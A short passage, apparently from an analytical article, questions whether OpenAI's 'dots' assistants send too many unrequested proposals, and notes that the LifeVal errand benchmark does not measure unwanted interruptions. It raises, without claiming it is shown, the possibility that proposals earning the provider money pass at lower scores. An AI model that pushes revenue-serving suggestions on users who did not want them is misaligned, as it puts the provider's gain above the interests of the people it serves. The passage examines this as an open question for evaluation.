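None of this shows that OpenAI has set its gate too low. Finding out would require knowing how many unrequested messages dots send, how many of them users wanted, and whether proposals that earn the provider money pass at lower scores than others. OpenAI's published test for everyday tasks, LifeVal, covers errands such as ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Its results can show that a dot is good at running errands, but users also need to know how often it will interrupt them with errands they don't want done.
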